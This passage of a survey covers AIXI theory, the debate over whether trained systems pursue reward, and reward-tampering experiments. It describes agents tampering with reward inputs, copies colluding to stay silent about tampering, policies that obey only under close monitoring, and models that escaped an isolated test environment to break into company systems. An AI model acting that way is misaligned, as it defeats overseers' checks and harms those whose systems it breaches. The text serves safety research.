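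An agent that cares only about its next reward will ignore a dogmatic prior's threats about later rewards, and such an AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction. More exploration would also expose a false threat, but the agent would have to take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter identified this danger in thorough exploration.

The choice of prior can either prevent tampering or lead to it. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step and could earn at most 1 by controlling its camera. If it assigns more than 30% probability to worlds where interfering with the camera brings 0 forever, it will leave the camera alone, however far ahead it plans. A different prior could make it dogmatic about a policy that includes tampering. The claim that AIXI would tamper therefore does not hold for every universal prior, and the 2022 argument needs its assumption that the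 agent has no large bias towards the distal model.

A designer who exploited this by making AIXI dogmatic about a safe policy would gain little, because they would first have to write that policy as a program and could then simply run it. The pessimistic agents of 2020 and 2026 make better use of a similar threat by attaching it to anything sufficiently new and letting mentors show what is safe.

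### An agent outside its world

None of AIXI's candidate programs produces the agent's own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who looks at the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. An *embedded* agent runs on hardware inside the world it tries to predict.

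Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI can raise the voltage on its processor. Doing so brings a reward of 1 instead of 0.7 for one step, but corrupts the circuits that choose its actions, so that it earns only 0.1 per step afterwards. AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing the best action at every step. It may therefore expect to keep earning 0.7 afterwards, and raise the voltage. Damage to the robot's camera would be easier to foresee, because it would show up in AIXI's inputs, and a candidate program can represent it as an ordinary consequence of an action.

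AIXI can model the box, the camera and the wire as well as it models anything else in its environment, so this blind spot doesn't protect the reward process, which lies on the input side. The blind spot matters after the agent takes control, because the agent then has to keep its own computer safe. AIXI can represent a power cut as the end of all reward, but it cannot represent a hacker who quietly rewrites the code that chooses its actions. Such an agent might be worse at holding on to power and more likely to wreck itself. Wyeth thinks critics exaggerate the flaw, because nobody has argued convincingly that a practical approximation of AIXI would destroy its own hardware in this way.

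The most direct fix is to let a single program produce both the actions and the observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. It treats its own behaviour as evidence, so pulling the left lever increases the weight of every program that predicted that action.

Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that probably no program it considers can perform, which makes it hard to prove anything about what it learns. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their very simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never fully converge on it. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment that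 runs forever. Whether it also does so for random environments remains open.

Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause the failure, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly. The theorems also concern prediction and do not directly address damaged hardware or reward tampering, so they do little to strengthen or weaken the argument that tampering would occur.

Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described in 2015. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle. Reflective AIXI can therefore represent worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, which ordinary AIXI cannot do. A program can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, but reflective AIXI still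 assumes unlimited computation.

Reflective AIXI gets its reward through its input, just as AIXI does, so the argument about the box and the camera applies unchanged. If anything, the argument is stronger for reflective AIXI because, unlike AIXI, it can model equally capable rivals and so should be better at anticipating AI systems that people deploy to stop it.

### Agents that model themselves

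Alexander Meulemans and his colleagues at Google developed this approach further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes that produce its actions along with everything else. It is hard to find a set of hypotheses that includes the real universe with the agent in it. They solve this problem with reflective oracles and with a related construction of their own. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth along the path it actually takes.

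An agent of this kind can regard its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that assigns probability *p* to the other copy making the same choice expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5 − 4*p* from defecting, so it will cooperate if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. In conventional game theory, each player should defect whatever it expects the other to do.

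Meulemans and his colleagues hope that this kind of reasoning could help large numbers of AI systems coordinate, since many of them share the same model. The same reasoning could also help them collude. If designers set one copy to report another's tampering, and both copies would gain more from silence, each may take its own silence as evidence that the other will stay silent. This risk of collusion through self-modelling supports Cohen's claim that other advanced agents would not reliably prevent a takeover.

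Self-modelling can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI may believe that an unfamiliar action will cause a disaster. An embedded agent may also believe that merely departing from its usual policy shows that it lives in a universe with little reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent considers its own policy optimal and never observes anything to contradict this. Such beliefs could keep an agent honest or tampering, depending on which policy they support.

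The framework does not yet cover the kind of embeddedness that matters most here, in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Its list of requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence sets these cases aside, and Meulemans and his colleagues describe safe self-modification as an open problem. Their agent models itself as part of the world, but the theory does not predict what it would do about a hacker or a voltage dial.

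### Goals other than reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter look for a version of AIXI whose goal a user can specify. They cite a 2022 argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people chose to give it. Their agent assigns a utility to every possible history of actions and observations, so the environment no longer has to send rewards.

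An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future make very little difference. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press the button eventually, but it always gains a little more by waiting another step.

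The designer also has to decide what value to assign to a history that ends. AIXI's predicted probabilities can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next, and they propose an agent that assigns it to the worst possible continuation.

The two readings can make opposite actions optimal. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, and values are scaled so that always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step,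 the lowest possible reward here, and always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, as it usually is in the argument about tampering, so changing the reading would not by itself weaken a standard reward maximizer's incentive to survive.

Replacing reward with a general utility function weakens the case that an agent will tamper with its reward signal, because there may be no signal to seize. It does much less to prevent the agent from falsifying its inputs, because the utility still depends on what the agent observes. An agent with a delusion box could forge a history that scores well, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does. Their knowledge-seeking agent also fits the general-utility framework but has less use for the box. A designer can specify either goal within this framework, but the framework does not identify a goal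 that is both useful and safe.

### The claim that learning agents approach AIXI

AIXI Labs, a safety organization that launched in July 2026, bases its work on its founders' belief that reinforcement learners with long horizons that never stop learning approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If so, theorems about cautious variants of AIXI could guide the design of safer agents built on language models. The founders, who include Wyeth, acknowledge that the claim needs more rigour and that they are unsure how these learners would converge on AIXI or how close they would get. Wyeth's more modest working position is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

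There are some reasons to expect large networks to become more like AIXI. Developers train them to predict extremely varied data, which is roughly what AIXI's mixture does, and then train them further for reward. Wyeth argues that people worry about these networks because they generalize well, and that to the extent they do, they should come to generalize somewhat like AIXI. Developers also want agents to learn while they carry out longer tasks. Such an agent might receive many rewards while it works, perhaps as part of its input. This would be much closer to AIXI's situation than a training run that ends before deployment.

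AIXI and current models are less alike in how they learn. AIXI updates exact probabilities on a single unbroken history, while developers adjust a network's parameters by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes its own comparison with current models, but leaves open whether training can make a network reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity. The convergence theorems also require a hypothesis that exactly matches the real world, which any practical approximation will probably lack.

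A further difficulty is that "some version of AIXI" is very broad. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed it so far. In this sense, an agent that always does nothing is a version of AIXI, and so is one that always tells the truth. The claim therefore predicts very little until someone specifies which priors training tends to produce. It would become informative if researchers could show, for example, that training gives similar weight to the distal and proximal models of reward.

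Even with a suitable prior, convergence in the limit may leave large errors in any particular system. Wyeth expects real systems to have, at best, the guarantees that still hold when constant factors change. Many guarantees for cautious agents depend on such constants. In the Golden Handcuffs theorem, for instance, the required penalty grows exponentially with a constant that depends on the programming language.

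### Reward as a teaching signal

A reader who replied to the AIXI Labs announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. In history-based reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the agent's task is to maximize it, but developers use reward to teach a system what they want it to do. Maximizing reward and learning what the developers want lead to the same behavior in a simple game that the agent is too weak to cheat at, but they can lead to different behavior in harder settings.

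The commenter accepts that the 2022 argument describes a learner that no reward scheme could teach reliably, but finds this unsurprising because such a learner solves a problem in which reward never had to convey any information. The commenter doesn't consider the magic box that always correctly reports how good the world is to be the critical simplification, because this kind of learner would ignore what the box was meant to convey.

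The commenter thinks assistance games are a better model. Cohen worries that an assistant might mistake the record of a person's behaviour for the person's goal. The commenter replies that people know their own observations come through eyes and ears, yet still learn what others want. The commenter also objects that the argument relies on ranking hypotheses about a person's goals much as AIXI would, although AIXI is not a solution to an assistance game.

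The objection also gives a reason to expect developers to keep avoiding AIXI-like agents. Developers now mostly combine pretraining with reinforcement learning in separate episodes, and keep the reward process fairly secure. Short episodes make behaviour easier to judge, and pretraining on human data may make it easier to predict how a system will generalize. The commenter expects developers to relax these arrangements only if they can still convey their intentions.

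This is a strong objection to treating convergence as inevitable. Getting better at prediction and planning does not by itself determine which goals a system becomes good at pursuing, and developers have every incentive to reject a training method that stops conveying what they want. The comparison with people also points to a weakness in assumption 3 of the 2022 argument. People expect others to mean something by their signals, and a system pretrained on human writing might share that expectation strongly enough to dismiss the proximal model. Cohen thinks pretraining instead makes the proximal model easier to think of. Both effects are possible, and the theory does not determine which is larger.

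Designers may use reward to signal what they want, but standard reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour preceded high reward, even when the reward came from a scoring fault. Calling reward a signal therefore doesn't solve the designer's problem, and according to the tampering argument, a sufficiently capable agent would defeat even a secure reward process. Developers' incentives to fix the signal also help only when they can see that it has failed. An agent waiting for a safe opportunity to take control would appear to be learning as intended until then.

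The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. The commenter's reassurance depends on short episodes, which leave an agent little time to profit from tampering, and on pretraining that keeps it near familiar behaviour. Both resemble safeguards that AIXI researchers have proposed. The founders' claim is about agents that have long horizons and keep learning, so its practical importance depends partly on whether developers build them. AIXI Labs says it would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

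To settle the rest, the commenter asks for a series of agents, each better than the last at learning what a person wants. The final agent should behave like AIXI and ignore what the person meant. Ideally, the early agents would resemble present systems and have short episodes, which would gradually lengthen over the series. A convincing series would show how improvement at the developers' own task could produce a reward maximizer, a step the convergence claim currently assumes.

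## Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but nothing guarantees that a neural network does. Developers use reward to adjust the network during training, and the resulting system may pursue reward itself or only something that accompanied it, such as a clean floor or a passed test. The 2022 argument about the box and the camera applies directly only to a system that pursues reward.

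### What reward does to a network

Developers commonly train language-model agents with *policy-gradient* methods. A network with parameters θ takes in a description *s* of its situation and puts out a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) for each action *a*. In the simplest version, the training program lets the network act, calculates a reward *R*, and changes the parameters:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

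The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest, and α sets the step size. A large reward makes the action much more likely in similar situations, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

Suppose a robot either bins a piece of rubbish or drives past it, and its only parameter is the natural logarithm of the odds of binning. The parameter starts at 0, so the robot bins rubbish half the time. With a learning rate α = 1 and a reward of 1, binning one piece adds 0.5 to the parameter and raises the probability to 62%. Binning another raises it to 71%.

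The training program calculates the reward, but the network does not receive it as an input. If the developers stop training the network and calculating rewards, the robot will go on binning rubbish as before. AIXI, by contrast, would detect that its reward had fallen to 0 and search for actions that would restore it.

If the robot's alternative to binning is a button that gives a reward of 10, and it starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it, there is about a 1% chance that it ever does so in 10,000 trials. If it never does, the reward of 10 never enters an update, and each reward for binning makes pressing the button slightly less likely. If the robot does press the button once, however, the probability jumps from one in a million to about 2%, and more presses will soon follow. AIXI could choose the button without ever having pressed it, as long as its world models predicted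 the reward.

### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained with reinforcement learning. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Many people expected sufficiently clever reinforcement learners to be reward optimizers, and some seemed to think this was true by definition.

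According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for binning rubbish is probably representing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to act on those representations. If the robot later learns that a button triggers training updates, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often. It has no reason to seek that outcome, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates.

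The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, since it would stop collecting rubbish if it learned to care about the button instead. The same reasoning underlies both Everitt and colleagues' 2016 theorem about realistic agents and the theorem's drawback. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, said that such an agent would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. People could therefore lose control of an agent even if it had no interest in reward.

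Turner also answers two arguments for expecting reward optimizers. The first is that reinforcement learning has been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter's result about thorough exploration also suggests. The second is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, most people want things other than spreading their genes, even though evolution selected them for doing so.

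Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and maximize its reward forever, but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real training process. Turner's argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods. For other systems, Turner suspects that whether they pursue reward depends on how much of their computation consists of searching through plans as they act. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about words, because the training algorithm does optimize for reward, but Turner's claim is about what the trained network pursues.

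Turner's argument refutes the inference that a system wants reward because reward shaped it. It doesn't show that reward-seeking is improbable, because that depends on which thoughts precede reward during training. Turner has since acknowledged that the 2022 essay wrongly assumed an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main goals form. Language models have read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including many descriptions of clever AI systems that want it. They may therefore have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

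By 2025, Turner considered reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce one spontaneously. To count as a counterexample, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and try to influence the reward signal itself, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximize reward. Turner classifies almost all the reward hacking seen so far as finding unintended solutions, such as copying a test's expected answers into a program, rather than as reward optimization.

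### Cohen's reply

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen rejects Turner's conclusion. He concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess by wanting only to win. But in his example of unfamiliar video games, the agent does not know beforehand what counts as winning.

Suppose that every new game offers ten moves, only one of which scores a point, and that the agent has 50 attempts per game. An agent that always plays the same move will average 5 points per game, while one that tries the moves in turn until one scores, and then repeats that move, will average 45.5. Training on many such games therefore strongly favours an agent that works out where points come from. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward and expects the strategy to carry over to other tasks.

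Cohen's opponents answered on Twitter that the agent could start with expectations about what counts as success and revise them for the game at hand, as people do. Cohen regards this as the same strategy described differently, because reward is the measure of success. He thinks an agent will probably consider the distal model, in which reward tracks the state of the world, but that his critics have confused this with the claim that it will consider only that model.

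The games show that habit alone is not enough for unfamiliar tasks, and that a capable agent needs some running estimate of how well it is doing. But the policy-gradient update does not supply this estimate, so the agent has to read the score from the screen or infer it. It might come to value the points on the screen, success as the game's designers understood it, or the reward number in the training program. If these always agreed in training, the agent's rewards do not favor any one of them over the others.

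Cohen's argument requires the agent to take seriously the possibility that its reward is the number in the training program, and to investigate it. Turner's robot could understand that possibility and still not investigate, because it wants clean floors and the answer would not affect them. Cohen and Turner disagree about whether a trained agent regards its goal as settled or as something it still has to learn from reward. An agent trained on many unfamiliar tasks is more likely to fit Cohen's description, while one trained for a long time on a single task could fit Turner's.

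Both sides also cite human behavior as evidence. Most people do not spend their lives stimulating their brains' reward systems, and Turner thinks this is because reinforcement has taught them to care about other things, such as dogs, and wireheading would conflict with those values. Cohen replies that the comparison works only if people acquire all their goals through reinforcement learning, which he considers plainly false. For example, people feel attracted to others before any romantic contact could have reinforced the desire.

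Cohen's opponents doubted that genes could create such desires directly, because a learned concept such as death probably has no predictable location in the brain for genes to target. He answers that genes evidently do create attraction directly, whatever the mechanism. He also suspects that people have instincts against the most obvious shortcuts, which would explain why people who are full find it disgusting and pointless to chew food and spit it out. If genes fix many of a person's goals directly, that person has no stream of evidence about those goals to tamper with.

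This is a good reason not to treat people as a counterexample to Cohen's argument. It may also support Turner's, because language models too begin reinforcement learning with concepts and dispositions that reward did not create. These come from pretraining on human writing, and they might restrain a model much as innate drives restrain people. The comparison is imperfect because, over many generations, evolution selected against people who pursued ruinous shortcuts, and pretraining includes no such process.

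### A test for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something weaker than Turner's reward optimizer. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Such a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to protect some other goal from further training. A model can hack rewards without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well.

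Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 40-point gap would measure how far they followed the grader's preference over the leadership's. Comparing two authorities helps rule out the simpler explanation that the copies used the style merely because the documents mentioned it.

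Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed only at capabilities. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In tests where a model had to break a promise or falsify a report to complete its task, a late version's honesty depended far more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

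The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result supports Cohen to the extent that reinforcement learning made a pretrained model more sensitive to the source of its reward. It does not meet Turner's definition, because a program in either coding style can complete the task, so the model could satisfy the grader without failing the task.

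### Inner misalignment

A system is *inner misaligned* if it pursues a goal other than the one its training signal rewarded. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

In a 2026 essay, Wyeth defended the AIXI perspective on AI safety as a halfway point between abstract theories of agency and practical machine learning. A sympathetic reader objected that the AIXI model does not account for inner misalignment. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so the model cannot represent a training process that aims at one goal and produces another.

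Wyeth answered that AIXI can show something similar, because a dogmatic prior can permanently mislead it about where its reward comes from. An AIXI convinced that running right brings reward and everything else brings disaster would behave much like the agent in the coin game. It would still be trying to get reward, though, so evidence that changed its belief would also change its behaviour. Cohen said that inner misalignment was first described in the AIXI framework, although he does not think it is a likely problem in highly advanced agents.

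Wyeth accepts that safety plans based on AIXI also depend on whether real systems reliably try to get reward, and describes three ways in which a system trained to do so might pursue something else as it became superintelligent:

- **A change at deployment.** Rewards may no longer alter the system's parameters as they did in training, so that whatever it was optimizing no longer makes sense.
- **A change on reflection.** The system may come to see itself as part of the world and reward as just another physical event, and stop caring about it. It might go on earning reward to avoid correction until it had a chance to act.
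- **A proxy from the start.** The system may always have preferred something that matched reward closely in training. A new year, a new president or a very strange prompt could then separate the two.

Any of these would undermine the remedies that rely on an agent's expectations about reward. For instance, the hugely negative reward in the Golden Handcuffs design would not deter a system that did not care about reward.

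After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth came to take reflection, and especially proxies, less seriously. Developers reward a competent general system on a very wide range of tasks, and conditions change several times between its early training and its later work. A proxy would have to match reward throughout. Wyeth also asks why a new date should change a system's goal but not its abilities. A goal that changes with the date resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. A system that generalized this way about goals might do the same about programming or physics, and then it would not be very capable.

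Simplicity is a good argument against goals that switch arbitrarily. If describing a date and a replacement goal takes 20 extra bits, a prior like AIXI's makes the switching goal about a million times less likely than the plain one. The argument is weaker against natural proxies for reward, because "do what the person who set the task would call success" may be no more complicated than "maximize the number that the training program calculates". These two goals differ only where the scoring goes wrong.

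Abilities and goals are also corrected in different ways. A false belief about programming makes programs fail, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to correct it. A goal that differs from reward does not look like a mistake to the system, and it may survive until training happens to penalize it. Wyeth remains uncertain, particularly about deployment and reflection, and does not think developers should ignore the problem. He considers a superintelligence dangerous by default whether it pursues reward or something else.

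### When breaking a rule pays

Reward can strengthen dangerous behaviour even in a system that does not want reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that receives a positive reward for accomplishing a mission and a negative one when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Reward optimization favours a violation when it brings more expected reward, after penalties, than respecting the rule. In a simple version where the agent keeps its mission reward even if the monitor catches it, the condition is

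$$s_v R-dP\;>\;s_c R\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d\;<\;\frac{(s_v-s_c)\,R}{P}$$

Here *R* is the mission reward, *P* the penalty and *d* the probability of detection. The chance of success is *s<sub>v</sub>* if the agent violates the rule and *s<sub>c</sub>* if it complies.

Suppose an agent receives 10 for completing its mission and loses 20 if it is caught breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 40% if it obeys. Obeying has an expected reward of 4. Breaking the rule has an expected reward of 9 minus the expected penalty, which is higher than 4 if the probability of detection is below 25%. When that probability is 40%, breaking the rule yields only 1, but if the agent learns to evade the monitor until the probability falls to 10%, it yields 7. Further training can therefore make the agent less safe while the rule, the penalty and the monitor stay the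 same. Tripling the penalty lowers the threshold to about 8%, which helps only until the agent learns to reduce the probability of detection below that.

In practice, a larger penalty may have even less effect. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares a group of attempts at the same task and standardizes their rewards. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth receives a penalty, the eighth's standardized score is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 20 or 2,000. In *TAP*'s experiments, most of the risky episodes still ended in a violation when the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8.

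Baum argues that when violations pay, reward optimization can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around and not as evidence about what the people who wrote them intended. Extra alignment training may not be enough to prevent this, because an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to obey only in the former. Suppose, with the original figures, that a monitor catches 80% of violations in half of the training episodes and 5% in the other half:

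| Policy | Value under close monitoring | Value under loose monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always break the rule | −7 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Break the rule only under loose monitoring | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The policy that obeys only under close monitoring earns the most reward. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) also argues that training selects for conditional compliance, and adds that agents can influence whether anyone notices a violation, for instance by choosing which tools to use. The underlying idea appeared earlier in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which argued that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying, and that an AI will learn to avoid getting caught.

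Using a separate mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) found that penalties can favour concealed over open cheating when concealment reduces reward by less than the penalty it avoids. Cheating that earns no reward gives no advantage in the model. Withholding the reward is therefore a better remedy if designers can do it, but they first have to recognize which successes came from cheating.

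Training can also affect how a model reasons. A policy-gradient update strengthens both a rewarded action and the written reasoning that led to it. If a model writes that a rule does not apply to the present case, breaks the rule and succeeds, the excuse becomes more likely next time, even though nobody scored the excuse itself. Baum calls this motivated reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports experiments in which models on every task produced more of it as training went on, and used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles.

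Baum thinks better monitors help, but that systems will keep finding ways around them as developers improve them. With sufficiently capable systems, even one such failure might be disastrous. Baum would prefer a method under which more training makes a system safer.

Turner's reply to the selection argument still limits what the incentive condition can show. Training may not find a policy that would earn more reward, and it can't reinforce a violation that the model never tries. How often this prevents training from reinforcing violations is an empirical question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help answer it. The incentive condition also doesn't depend on the model's motives. A model that had acquired a habit of working around restrictions would earn the same reward as one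 that calculated its chances of getting caught.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full capabilities. The models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test.

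Baum finds it puzzling that a model trained on human text was capable enough to carry out such an attack, yet acted against safety instructions it appeared to understand. The incentive analysis offers an explanation. If training rewarded breaking rules, a model could learn to explain a rule correctly when asked about it and still disregard it in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise connects the incident with misalignment in training and reward hacking, and with difficult tasks that had no safe exit.

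Baum's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that similar violations had earned more reward than compliance during training. The incident also does not settle the dispute between Turner and Cohen, because a model that wanted a high score and a model that only wanted to solve the problem could have carried out the same attack. Their motives would matter more when OpenAI tried to correct them. A model that wanted a high score might behave well as soon as it believed that graders were penalizing break-ins, and resume them when it believed that nobody was checking.

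## Experiments on reward tampering in trained agents and language models

After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it is hard to establish what a model was trying to get. In an experiment, researchers control what an agent can change and what it trains on, and they can count how often it interferes with its reward. The experiments so far use small or artificial settings. In several of them, the agent exploits a badly specified task while its reward process stays intact, which is weaker evidence for the theory than tampering would be.

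### Early tests in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an early set of tests built by DeepMind researchers, several of whom had proved theorems about AIXI-like agents. Each test is a grid world of at most ten squares by ten. The agent receives one score as its reward, and a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

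In the boat race, the agent receives a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. It can earn the same reward by sailing round the track or by stepping back and forth on one arrow, and both algorithms learned to step back and forth. This is a poorly specified task rather than a case of tampering, because the reward process worked as designed.

The tomato garden effectively contains a delusion box. The agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out per step. On one square, the agent puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. This is input tampering, because the bucket falsifies the reward function's input. Neither algorithm had to understand the bucket to learn this. An agent that reaches the square by a random move collects a high reward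 there, and training makes it more likely to return. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the square isn't an ingenious sprinkler system, since its reward would be the same in either case.

Two other worlds test how agents respond to changes to themselves. In one, a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin gives a small reward but makes the agent move at random 90% of the time. Rainbow, an off-policy method, drank the whisky. The same algorithm learned to walk around the whisky when it used an on-policy update rule. In the other world, the agent is sometimes interrupted in a corridor, and a button disables the interruption. The on-policy A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. Everitt and Hutter's analysis of self-modification predicts this pattern, because an algorithm that accounts for changes to itself avoids damage but also resists interruption.

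### Reward stored in movable blocks

In most simulators, reward reaches the agent through a channel that it cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes this protection. Its three-dimensional world stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. A program repositions the second block at every step to record the latest reward, but it never moves the first one back. The agent can therefore falsify one reading by moving the second block, or all later readings by moving the first.

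Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. A reference agent that received the true reward directly earned 14.8. The reference agent still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, even though it gained nothing from this, so a rate of about 6% can arise by accident.

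The proposed remedy, *decoupled approval*, makes two changes. First, a supervisor rates how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize its next rating. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the supervisor's rating of the other.

Suppose that tampering adds some amount *c* to whatever answer the supervisor gives. Writing δ(*s*, *k*) for the honest rating of action *k* in state *s*, the average policy-gradient update is

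$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The agent chose the two actions independently, so the last term is a product of two averages. The second average is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in one action's probability is offset by decreases in the others. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

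For example, suppose the honest rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, tampering adds 10 to the rating, and the agent does each half the time. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. If it asks about an independent action, the extra 10 is added half the time whichever action it asks about. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering 5, so the difference between them is the same as in the honest ratings.

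| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
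| Reference agent with the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Agents that maximized only their next approval tampered when their route to the apples brought them close to a block, but they did not seek blocks out. This fits the argument for myopia, although the comparison does not isolate myopia's effect, because approval also gives the agent more information than ordinary reward does. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the accidental rate.

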